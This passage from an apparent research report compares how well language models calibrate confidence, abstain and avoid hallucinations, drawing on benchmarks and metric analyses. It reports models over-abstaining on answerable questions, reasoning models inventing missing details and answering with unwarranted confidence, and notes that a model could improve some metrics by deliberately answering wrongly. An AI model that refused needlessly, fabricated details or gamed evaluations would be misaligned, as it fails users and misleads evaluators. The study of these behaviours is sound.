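Penalties can also make a model useless by teaching it to always abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with fixed penalties, and the one trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. Their results for a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics can be compared under two different penalties for wrong answers. The scores are points per 100 problems, calculated from the reported rates.

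| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 60 | 35 |

The mild penalty removed nearly half the errors and lost only one right answer per hundred problems. The heavy penalty removed another 3.5 errors per hundred but lost about 25 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error loses more than about 7 points, corresponding to a threshold of about 0.88. As in the worked example, the ranking depends on how many points an error loses, and here ranking by accuracy alone would put the model with the most errors first.

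A model that abstains too often can also have high accuracy on the questions it answers. At t = 0.5, Moon's checkpoints with the added line answered 7% of questions and got 82% of those right. Moon then took the answers the same checkpoints gave when told never to abstain, and kept those whose P(True) was above 0.5 after recalibration. This policy answered 46% of questions and got only 71% of those right, but its gain over always abstaining was nearly four times as large. The gain depended on suitable recalibration data. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to a set about more obscure subjects, the policy did worse than always abstaining at t = 0.75.

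Models sometimes abstain when the threshold they are given doesn't call for it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of four-option multiple-choice questions when told to use a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess has a 25% chance of being correct.

A different kind of test uses questions that nobody could answer as posed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) includes one about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises, some depend on opinion or on events after the model's training, and some leave out necessary details. The researchers made part of the set by deleting everything but the final question from ordinary mathematics and science problems.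 A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, which included asking for the missing detail, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, is the check for excessive caution and was generally high. Across 20 models, recall varied widely by dataset and was hardly better in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average.

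Training for reasoning made two models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, while accuracy on answerable reasoning problems rose. Giving the reasoning models more tokens to think with raised accuracy further, but abstention either didn't improve or declined. Yoon and colleagues had found that reasoning improves stated confidence, but they tested only questions that have answers. A model can apparently get better at rating its answers without getting better at noticing that a question has no answer.

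Both of those reasoning models learned by imitating written-out reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of a right-or-wrong reward. Tülu 3 comes closer, because its developers published checkpoints from each stage of its post-training. Instruction tuning and training on human preferences raised abstention in most categories, and the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, lowered it. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include none of the current leading ones.

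The reasoning models often wrote about their uncertainty while thinking but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't abstain on the latter. The models therefore fail partly because they don't act on information they already have, and instructions can partly correct this. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when a model shouldn't answer, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often, with no significant loss of precision.

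## What successive generations of models show

The ideal way to test whether gains in accuracy have worsened calibration would be to ask each new model for probabilities on the same questions, but developers don't publish such a series. The fullest outside record comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, and covers abstention rather than probabilities.

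### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tested them on models from many labs to make sure they were hard enough. Models answer from memory, without web search. The researchers prompt each model to give only the answer and to admit when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A Gemini model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

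If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies with those four grades, the three scores are

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 39 right, about 49 wrong, and about 12 partly right or unanswered, so its net score was about −10.

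Any two of the scores determine the third. With all three as percentages,

hallucination rate = 100 × (accuracy − net score) / (100 − accuracy)

This fills some gaps in the published record. Artificial Analysis often rounds its headline figures to whole numbers, so a rate calculated this way can be off by about four points.

The net score subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so the score is not an open rubric of the kind Kalai's team proposed. One model may answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong and another only when it is nearly certain, and both are reasonable readings of the instruction.

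### What the scores leave out

A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. The most cautious of the 36 still attempted 42% of the questions.

The hallucination rate is even easier to lower without knowing anything. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for March 2026 includes Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that got under 1% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate was 32%, lower than that of almost every leading model. By September, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%.

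The rate also changes when a model learns new facts, even if its responses to all other questions stay the same. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 300. Its rate is 300 of 600, or 50%. It then learns the answers to 200 more questions. If it used to abstain on all 200, it now has 300 errors and 100 abstentions, and its rate is 75%. If it used to get all 200 wrong, it now has 100 errors and 300 abstentions, and its rate is 25%. As accuracy rises, the rate covers fewer and generally harder questions, so two generations' rates are measured on different sets of questions.

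An abstention also gives less information than a probability, because it shows only that a model's confidence, if the model acts on it, fell below some unknown cutoff. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might have 90% confidence on 400 questions, 50% on 300 and 10% on 300. The table shows its scores under three cutoffs.

| Answers at a confidence of | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
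|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 540 | 460 | 54% | 100% | 8 |
| 50% or more | 510 | 190 | 51% | 39% | 32 |
| 90% | 360 | 40 | 36% | 6% | 32 |

Calibration and discrimination are the same in every row, but the hallucination rate ranges from 6% to 100%. A change in that rate from one generation to the next could therefore come from a new cutoff, better or worse discrimination, or different knowledge. Looking at right and wrong answers as shares of all questions narrows down the possible causes.

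### Where accuracy rose and abstention fell

The next table shows successive flagship models from three developers on the first version of the benchmark. Most figures come from the March 2026 leaderboard. The hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.1 comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), because the March leaderboard lists 0%, which is impossible given the model's launch scores and probably marks a missing value. GPT-5.5's accuracy and net score come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1's from September. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

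| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 38% | 54% | 87% | −15 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 49% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 32% | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 45% | 80% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | about 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
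| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 46% | 32% | 60% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46% | 33% | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | about 73% | 43 |

With 6,000 questions, chance shifts accuracy by only about one point either way. But GPT-5's accuracy was 39% at launch and 41% four months later, so small differences between scores measured on different dates mean little.

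The split is clearest in the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Accuracy rose by 6 points, but errors rose by 13 and the net score fell below zero. Part of the change came from the higher reasoning setting. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 guessed more than GPT-5.1 without being more accurate. Both answered 38% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.2 answered 38% wrongly, compared with 32% for GPT-5.1.

The pattern is subtler in Anthropic's mid-sized models. With reasoning on, accuracy and the share of wrong answers both rose from 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 32% for Sonnet 4.5, so each model had a net score of about 0. The older model would have been better for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one, even though it ranked well below the newer one on accuracy.

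Accuracy and the hallucination rate also rose together from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. But the newer model gave 17 more right answers per hundred questions and 13 fewer wrong ones, so it is better for every user, however heavily they penalize errors. GPT-5.5 likewise gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5.2, while its hallucination rate rose. The rate rose in both cases because wrong answers fell by a smaller proportion than the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. The newer models knew more, but they were more likely to guess when they didn't know the answer.

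The step from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is an intermediate case. The rate rose by 12 points, but the newer model gave about ten more right answers per hundred questions and only one more wrong one. It seems to have answered many questions that Opus 4.1 declined and to have got most of them right. A user would object to this change only if a wrong answer did about ten times as much harm as a right answer did good.

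### Where developers reversed it

Google reversed the pattern in one model generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost exactly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its hallucination rate was 41 percentage points lower. Per hundred questions, it gave about 18 fewer answers that were fully right or fully wrong, and nearly all of that reduction was in wrong answers. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined that many questions at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers per hundred questions, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than one.

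That is fairly strong evidence of discrimination, because a model can only drop its errors and keep its right answers if it can tell which are likely to be which. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have known more than Gemini 3 Pro, and new right answers could have replaced some of those it lost by being more cautious. The abstention data aren't enough to separate the effect of better discrimination from that of greater knowledge.

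GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z AI, cut errors even further. With reasoning on, its predecessor GLM-4.7 got 29% of the questions right and 64% wrong, while GLM-5 got 27% right and 25% wrong. Earlier, GPT-5.1 had given three fewer right answers per hundred questions than GPT-5, and 17 fewer wrong ones. None of these improvements would show on an accuracy leaderboard, where all three models rank slightly below their predecessors.

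OpenAI's next generation moved in the same direction. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the benchmark with a net score of 44, more than twice GPT-5.5's. Three Claude configurations took the top three places for accuracy, and the third scored 65%, so Astra's accuracy was at most 65%. Its hallucination rate was therefore at most about 62%, compared with about 86% for GPT-5.5.

By March 2026 Artificial Analysis had made AA-Omniscience one of the ten tests in its Intelligence Index, its main ranking of models, so errors on factual questions now lowered a model's headline score. Kalai and colleagues had called for this kind of change. But the benchmark does not fully explain the drop in guessing. OpenAI had already cut guessing sharply in GPT-5.1, which it released a week before the benchmark's launch, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, released after the launch, guessed more again.

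A model's reasoning setting can matter as much as its generation. GPT-5.2 answered 13 more questions per hundred at xhigh effort than at medium, and got slightly fewer than half of those 13 right. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers with reasoning on (32%, down from 45%), and its accuracy rose from 41% to 46%. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes models worse at abstaining therefore doesn't hold for every developer's models, at least on questions that have answers.

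### The leading models in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which removed saturated questions. It warns that most models score lower as a result, even though they haven't got worse. Removing a question that a model always answers correctly lowers the model's accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, because that rate excludes correct answers. But Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 67% to 68% between versions, so the revision must have affected scores in other ways too. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared.

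These are the leading scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026. The limits for Gemini 4 Argon follow from its absence from the top three net scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 49% | 4% | at most 46 |

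Claude Opus 5.5 came between Carbon and Fable, with a net score of 48. Fable was the most accurate model, but it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 5% for Carbon. Fable is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger.

Two weeks later, in an article on OpenAI's newest models, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. So at the end of 2026, OpenAI's leading model still guessed on more than half the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Google's models mostly declined to answer.

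Google's low rates don't seem to come from training on the test. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

### Stated confidence on easy and hard questions

Abstention rates can't show whether a model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Testing this requires asking models for probabilities. In the preregistered study that introduced LifeEval, Michael and colleagues gave LifeEval and five other question sets to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

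That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. On school science questions and SAT reading passages, where most scored above 90%, all but the smallest models were underconfident. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues note that noise is enough to produce it. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier.

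OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 show that a more accurate model can be worse calibrated on easy questions. Each cell gives the value for GPT-4o and then for o3.

| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic | 36% → 97% | 86% → 82% | 0.50 → 0.15 |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% → 86% | 93% → 83% | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| SAT reading | 93% → 98% | 79% → 76% | 0.15 → 0.22 |
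| School science | 97% → 98% | 92% → 83% | 0.05 → 0.15 |

On the last two sets, accuracy rose and calibration got worse, but the cause was underconfidence. A user who followed o3's percentages would waste time checking many correct answers but would miss few errors. On the logic puzzles, o3 got nearly three times as many right as GPT-4o while stating slightly less confidence. Most of its large improvement in ECE came from its higher accuracy, as expected from the formula for a model with constant confidence. The logic set had only 86 usable questions, and the reading set had 173.

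Overconfidence also increased from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, in a test where the models rated answers that the researchers supplied. About 52% of the answers were true, but average confidence rose from 60% to 96%. Even if Sonnet 4 gave every true answer 100%, it must have given the false ones at least 91% on average. The ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.45, and accuracy can't explain the change because it was the same for every model. The prompt presented the answers as the model's own, which is known to increase overconfidence. On the other five sets, the two models' ECEs differed by no more than 0.06, so the increase may reflect Sonnet 4's response to that prompt more than a general decline in calibration.

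On LifeEval, the stated confidence of reasoning models correlated with the true probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But the true probabilities come from public life tables, which some models appear to have memorised. A language model acting as judge found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, half of those from o3, and none of those from Claude Haiku 3.

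Scores on Humanity's Last Exam illustrate the opposite end of the hard-easy effect. Its 2,500 expert questions were very hard for the models of 2025. In the study of verbal confidence and penalties described earlier, ten frontier models had ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85 on it. Hu and colleagues name its leaderboard as one of the few efforts to include calibration when evaluating models. But on questions this hard, ECE tends to fall as accuracy rises, whether or not models get better at judging their answers. Artificial Analysis now also runs a revised set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Its scores are not comparable with the original's, just as scores on the two versions of AA-Omniscience are not comparable with each other.

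### Forecasts of real events

Forecasts of real events allow a fairer comparison, because all the models predict the same events and so share an uncertainty term. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model gave a probability from the question alone, without web search or market prices.

The study reports Murphy's terms for one of Anthropic's Opus models but does not identify the version. The skill scores in the last row can be calculated from the other rows.

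| | Events settled by the end of 2024 | Events settled from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Brier skill score (higher is better) | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The model's Brier score was better on the later events, even though it could have learned the outcomes of the earlier ones in training. In the decomposition, resolution fell, as expected for unfamiliar events, but calibration improved and the later outcomes were more lopsided, which lowered the uncertainty term. Neither set of forecasts was much better than stating the base rate every time, and the two were about equally good by that measure.

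Newer versions of Claude forecast no better than older ones. On the later events, the Brier score rose by 0.009 from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017), so the newer model was significantly worse. The score rose by 0.004 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which could be chance. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 36% to 46% between the same two Opus models and from 32% to 40% between the Sonnets, so knowing more facts evidently did not improve these forecasts.

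The decline from Opus 4.1 to 4.6 is weaker evidence than its interval suggests. In the scores by subject, 34 geopolitical questions account for about a third of the decline, and another 64 on politics bring the share to nearly half. If several questions concerned the same war or election, their errors are not independent and the true interval is wider. The result for the Sonnets may be understated. The researchers meant the later events to be new to every model, but by their own estimates Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026. Its training data could therefore have included the outcomes of about 480 of the roughly 1,150 events used to compare the two Sonnets, yet it did no better than the earlier model.

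The four Claude models also made similar mistakes. On the later events, the squared errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.75 on average. Upgrading therefore changed the forecasts rather little, and averaging several Claude models would not remove much of the error.

These models are no longer the latest, and they had no current information, which is a severe handicap in forecasting. The study also cites ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions, on which expert forecasters beat the leading models of 2025. In another test it cites, with 300 questions from the exchange Kalshi, frontier models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than the base rate.

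### What developers report

The developers could supply the missing series, since they have every model they have trained and can read its token probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report included calibration curves. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues looked for anything similar in later reports and found no calibration metric in any of the 29 documents they list. The documents come from ten developers and cover models including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Claude 3 to Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1.

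Hu and colleagues describe the list as covering every major frontier release since GPT-4, but it omits GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and stops before the Claude Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models. Their criterion is also narrow, because it requires a comparison of confidence with correctness. This excludes reports that give only error and abstention rates on factual questions, although those rates revealed the differences between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Even a complete set of abstention rates could not replace the curves, for the reasons shown in the three-cutoff example.

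They also reject the view that calibration will improve by itself as models become more capable. Much of their evidence concerns properties other than calibration, such as the variety of a model's text and the entropy reported by Cao and colleagues. Results from successive models support their position more directly. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate fell by about 31 points, rose by 28 and then rose again, while accuracy ended 16 points higher. Gemini's hallucination rate stayed near 90% while its accuracy rose by 17 points, and then the rate fell by 41 points with no gain in accuracy.

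## Which metrics would show the split

Even if developers published confidence data for every model, the common metrics would disagree about whether a new model's confidence was better than the old one's. These are the scores of the older and newer models from the worked example, which answer the same 1,000 questions:

| Metric | Older model | Newer model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | Newer |
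| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.12 | Older |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.190 | 0.166 | Newer |
| Brier skill score (higher is better) | 0.24 | −0.04 | Older |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.625 | Older |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.317 | 0.155 | Newer |

A reader who saw only accuracy, the Brier score and the risk-coverage area would miss the decline in the newer model's confidence. ECE, skill and AUROC show it, but a model can improve all three by giving wrong answers on purpose.

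### AUROC

The AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The newer model gives 95% confidence to 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and 80% confidence to the rest. The right answer therefore has higher confidence in 0.85 × 0.40 = 34% of pairs and equal confidence in 57%, so the AUROC is 0.34 + 0.57/2 = 0.625.

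Extra right answers don't improve the AUROC unless they change how confidence is spread. The newer model's lower AUROC is therefore a direct sign that its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC doesn't measure overconfidence or the number of errors.

Suppose the newer model answers "banana" with 0% confidence to the 200 questions where its confidence was lower. It loses 120 right answers, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. But its AUROC rises to 0.81 and its skill to 0.49, while its ECE falls to 0.08 and its Brier score to 0.110. Of the metrics in the table, only accuracy and the risk-coverage area get worse.

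A test that mixes easy and hard subjects also inflates the AUROC. The model described earlier, which states 95% confidence on every arithmetic question and 35% on every biographical one, has an AUROC of 0.83 when the subjects are pooled but only 0.5 within each subject.

### The risk-coverage curve

A system can use confidence to decide which answers to keep and which to withhold or pass to a person. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of questions the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those answers. If each error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among the answers kept. The risk-coverage curve plots that rate as the system drops its least confident answers.

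| Share of answers kept, most confident first | Errors, older model | Errors, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 45% | 15% |
| 60% | 37% | 15% |
| 40% | 20% | 15% |

The newer model has a lower error rate at every level of coverage because its error rate is much lower before any answers are dropped, even though its confidence scores are worse at identifying errors. Dropping answers lowers the older model's error rate from 50% to 20%, but the newer model's only from 20% to 15%. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, the area under the curve depends on both the model's error rate and how well the score ranks its answers.

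Accuracy strongly affects the area. Even if the older model's confidence separated its right and wrong answers perfectly, its area would be 0.153, barely better than the newer model's actual 0.155. Some researchers subtract the area for a perfect ranking, as *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does, but the newer model still does better, with an excess of 0.134 against the older model's 0.163. The order reverses only if a tester divides this excess by its value for a random ranking. On that scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random, the older model scores 0.47 and the newer one 0.75.

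The curve is also hard to game because it depends on accuracy. Answering "banana" to the 200 less certain questions would raise the newer model's error rate at full coverage from 20% to 32% and wouldn't lower it at any other coverage level.

The curve is also easy to read when two models are about equally accurate. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 92.7% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 92.4% of the time. On the 30% of answers in which each was most confident, Sonnet was right 98.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 96.8%, so Sonnet had less than half as many errors among them. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 85.3% on all its answers to 11.3% on the tenth in which it was most confident, when it should have risen.

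Gemini 3.1 Pro's curve in that study was flat, so its confidence didn't help in choosing answers. But on AA-Omniscience the same model gave far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor and almost as many right ones. The questions differed, but the model's decisions to abstain may also draw on information that its reported confidence leaves out, so testers should measure both abstention and reported confidence.

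### Why a low ECE is not enough

As shown earlier, a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question has an ECE of zero, but its resolution is also zero and its AUROC is 0.5. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports the Brier and log scores as its main results and ECE as a secondary one so that such a model doesn't look strong.

The zero ECE also holds only for the questions on which the tester measured the model's accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time overall and always states 80% confidence has an ECE of 0.30 on a subject where it gets half the answers right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* considers the extreme case of only the questions a model got wrong, where any confidence above zero is miscalibrated.

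*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, a November 2026 study, shows how useful a low ECE is in practice for systems that act automatically on answers whose confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. The researchers tested a small Google model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on 10,705 questions, and it answered 81% correctly. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which a given passage contains the answer.

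The researchers then compared eight ways of scoring those answers. One was a "confidence head", a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after it answers. They trained it on about 75,000 graded answers. They also trained three "metamodels", which see only the text of the passage, question and answer. The other four methods needed no training on these questions:

- the average token probability of the answer
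- a probability that the model states along with its answer
- a second call in which the same model judges the answer
- Laya, a separate model built to return probabilities instead of text

The next table gives the results for six of the eight. The last column is the share of all answers that the system could automate while keeping the automated ones at least 95% accurate.

| Method | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | AUROC | Automated at 95% |
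|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Best metamodel (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Second call as judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

The three methods with the lowest ECE automate almost nothing, while the confidence head has three times their ECE and automates most of the work. The model's stated probabilities took only eight distinct values and stayed close to its overall accuracy, so both the calibration error and the resolution in Murphy's decomposition were low. The head was underconfident but ranked the answers well. About 43% of the answers it sent to a person were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

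The head's Brier score was 0.16, no better than stating the overall accuracy every time, because its calibration error cancelled out its resolution. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve that converts scores into probabilities, cut the head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, the best of the eight. The same correction left the stated probabilities with a Brier score of 0.15 because they had little resolution.

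The AUROC doesn't fully predict the last column either. Token probability and all three metamodels had an AUROC of 0.80 but automated between 9% and 23% of the answers. The share automated under a strict target depends on how many errors are among the highest-scoring answers, whereas the AUROC averages over the whole range.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) measure how many right answers a model loses when it abstains to meet a strict error target. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. They estimate the loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only for an AUROC of at least 0.95. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

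By a similar calculation, cutting errors from 19% to 5% in the gated-automation results lost about 27% of the right answers with the confidence head and about 82% with token probability. Token probability, a real score with an AUROC of 0.80, therefore lost far more right answers than the simulated score with an AUROC of 0.71. Yona and colleagues warn against relying on the AUROC alone and recommend publishing the whole curve. They also want developers who claim to have reduced hallucinations to show more right answers at the same error rate, because a model can lower its error rate just by refusing more often.

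The study's ranking of methods may not carry over to larger models because it tested only one small model. The 164 questions that didn't come from SQuAD were too few to separate the methods. The consulting company that employs the researchers paid for the work, and their code is not public. The calibration figures depended on how the researchers graded answers. The SQuAD training questions had one accepted answer each, while the test questions often had several. When the researchers graded the test questions against a single answer too, the head's calibration error fell by about half.

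### What resolution adds to the effort ratings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in their study of May 2026, used the same decomposition to compare confidence with other kinds of self-rating, such as effort and ability. The researchers stretched each 1-to-10 scale to run from 0 to 1 and reversed effort, on the assumption that harder work means a lower chance of success. The 38 tasks ranged from programming to recognising emotions. These are averages over the 12 models for four of the seven ratings, calculated from the published terms:

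| Rating | Calibration error, standard tasks | Resolution, standard tasks | Calibration error, hard tasks | Resolution, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| Pleasantness | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.013 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that effort had the lowest ECE for every model on both sets of tasks. That can't be right for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the standard tasks, because its reversed effort ratings understated its success rate by an average of 17 points, while its confidence ratings understated it by less than 3. But effort did have a much lower ECE than confidence on average.

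This alone would be weak evidence for using effort, because a 1-to-10 rating is not a probability and its calibration error depends on how the researchers convert it to one. The six main models got between 27% and 52% right on the hard tasks, so any rating that stays near the middle of its scale, as pleasantness did, will look fairly well calibrated.

Resolution depends only on how the ratings group the answers, so stretching or reversing the scale can't create it. Effort ratings had more than twice the resolution of confidence ratings on both sets of tasks, and higher resolution for all 12 models on the hard set. Because the researchers pooled the tasks, some of this advantage may come from effort ratings separating hard kinds of task from easy ones. But effort kept much of its predictive value after they adjusted for outside ratings of difficulty.

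They also asked six models to rate themselves before a hard question and then either answer or abstain. Claude got 28% right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35% after rating its confidence and 39% after rating its effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash's effort ratings also ranked the questions better than its confidence ratings did, but it hardly ever abstained, so its accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%. Good resolution therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to answer.

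### Does calibration error matter if it can be corrected?

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give calibration error when comparing models. Some consider it easy to fix, because anyone with some graded answers can relabel a model's confidence levels, as Brier advised his rain forecasters to do. Relabelling can't add discrimination that the model lacks, so these researchers think a ranking should use accuracy and discrimination.

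*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds that relabelling the scores without changing their order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, as it does the AUROC.

Experiments support the claim that miscalibration is easy to repair. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports that simple rescaling cut one small model's calibration error from 0.189 to 0.037. Temperature scaling raised another model's error from 0.093 to 0.144 because that model stated only a few distinct probabilities, but Platt scaling lowered it to 0.007. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used 1,000 labelled examples for each dataset and often cut a version of ECE from above 0.400 to below 0.030.

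That study also warns that Platt scaling destroyed the resolution of the models' confidence, but Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence as long as its fitted slope is positive. More likely, the original confidence contained little information, so the correction moved every value towards the average. Methods that merge confidence levels can lose some real discrimination, but Resin avoided this with the image classifiers by drawing straight lines between the steps of the isotonic curve.

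In the worked example, relabelling the newer model's confidence levels as 85% and 60% improves its Brier score from 0.166 to 0.150. If those rates were estimated from only 100 graded answers at each level, the calibration error would average about 0.0015, a tenth of the original 0.016. The older model is already calibrated, so its Brier score stays at 0.190.

The repair therefore widens the newer model's lead, but it doesn't settle which model is better under this view. The newer model is more accurate, but the older one discriminates better, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.625. Ranking on both accuracy and discrimination still requires deciding how much each one counts.

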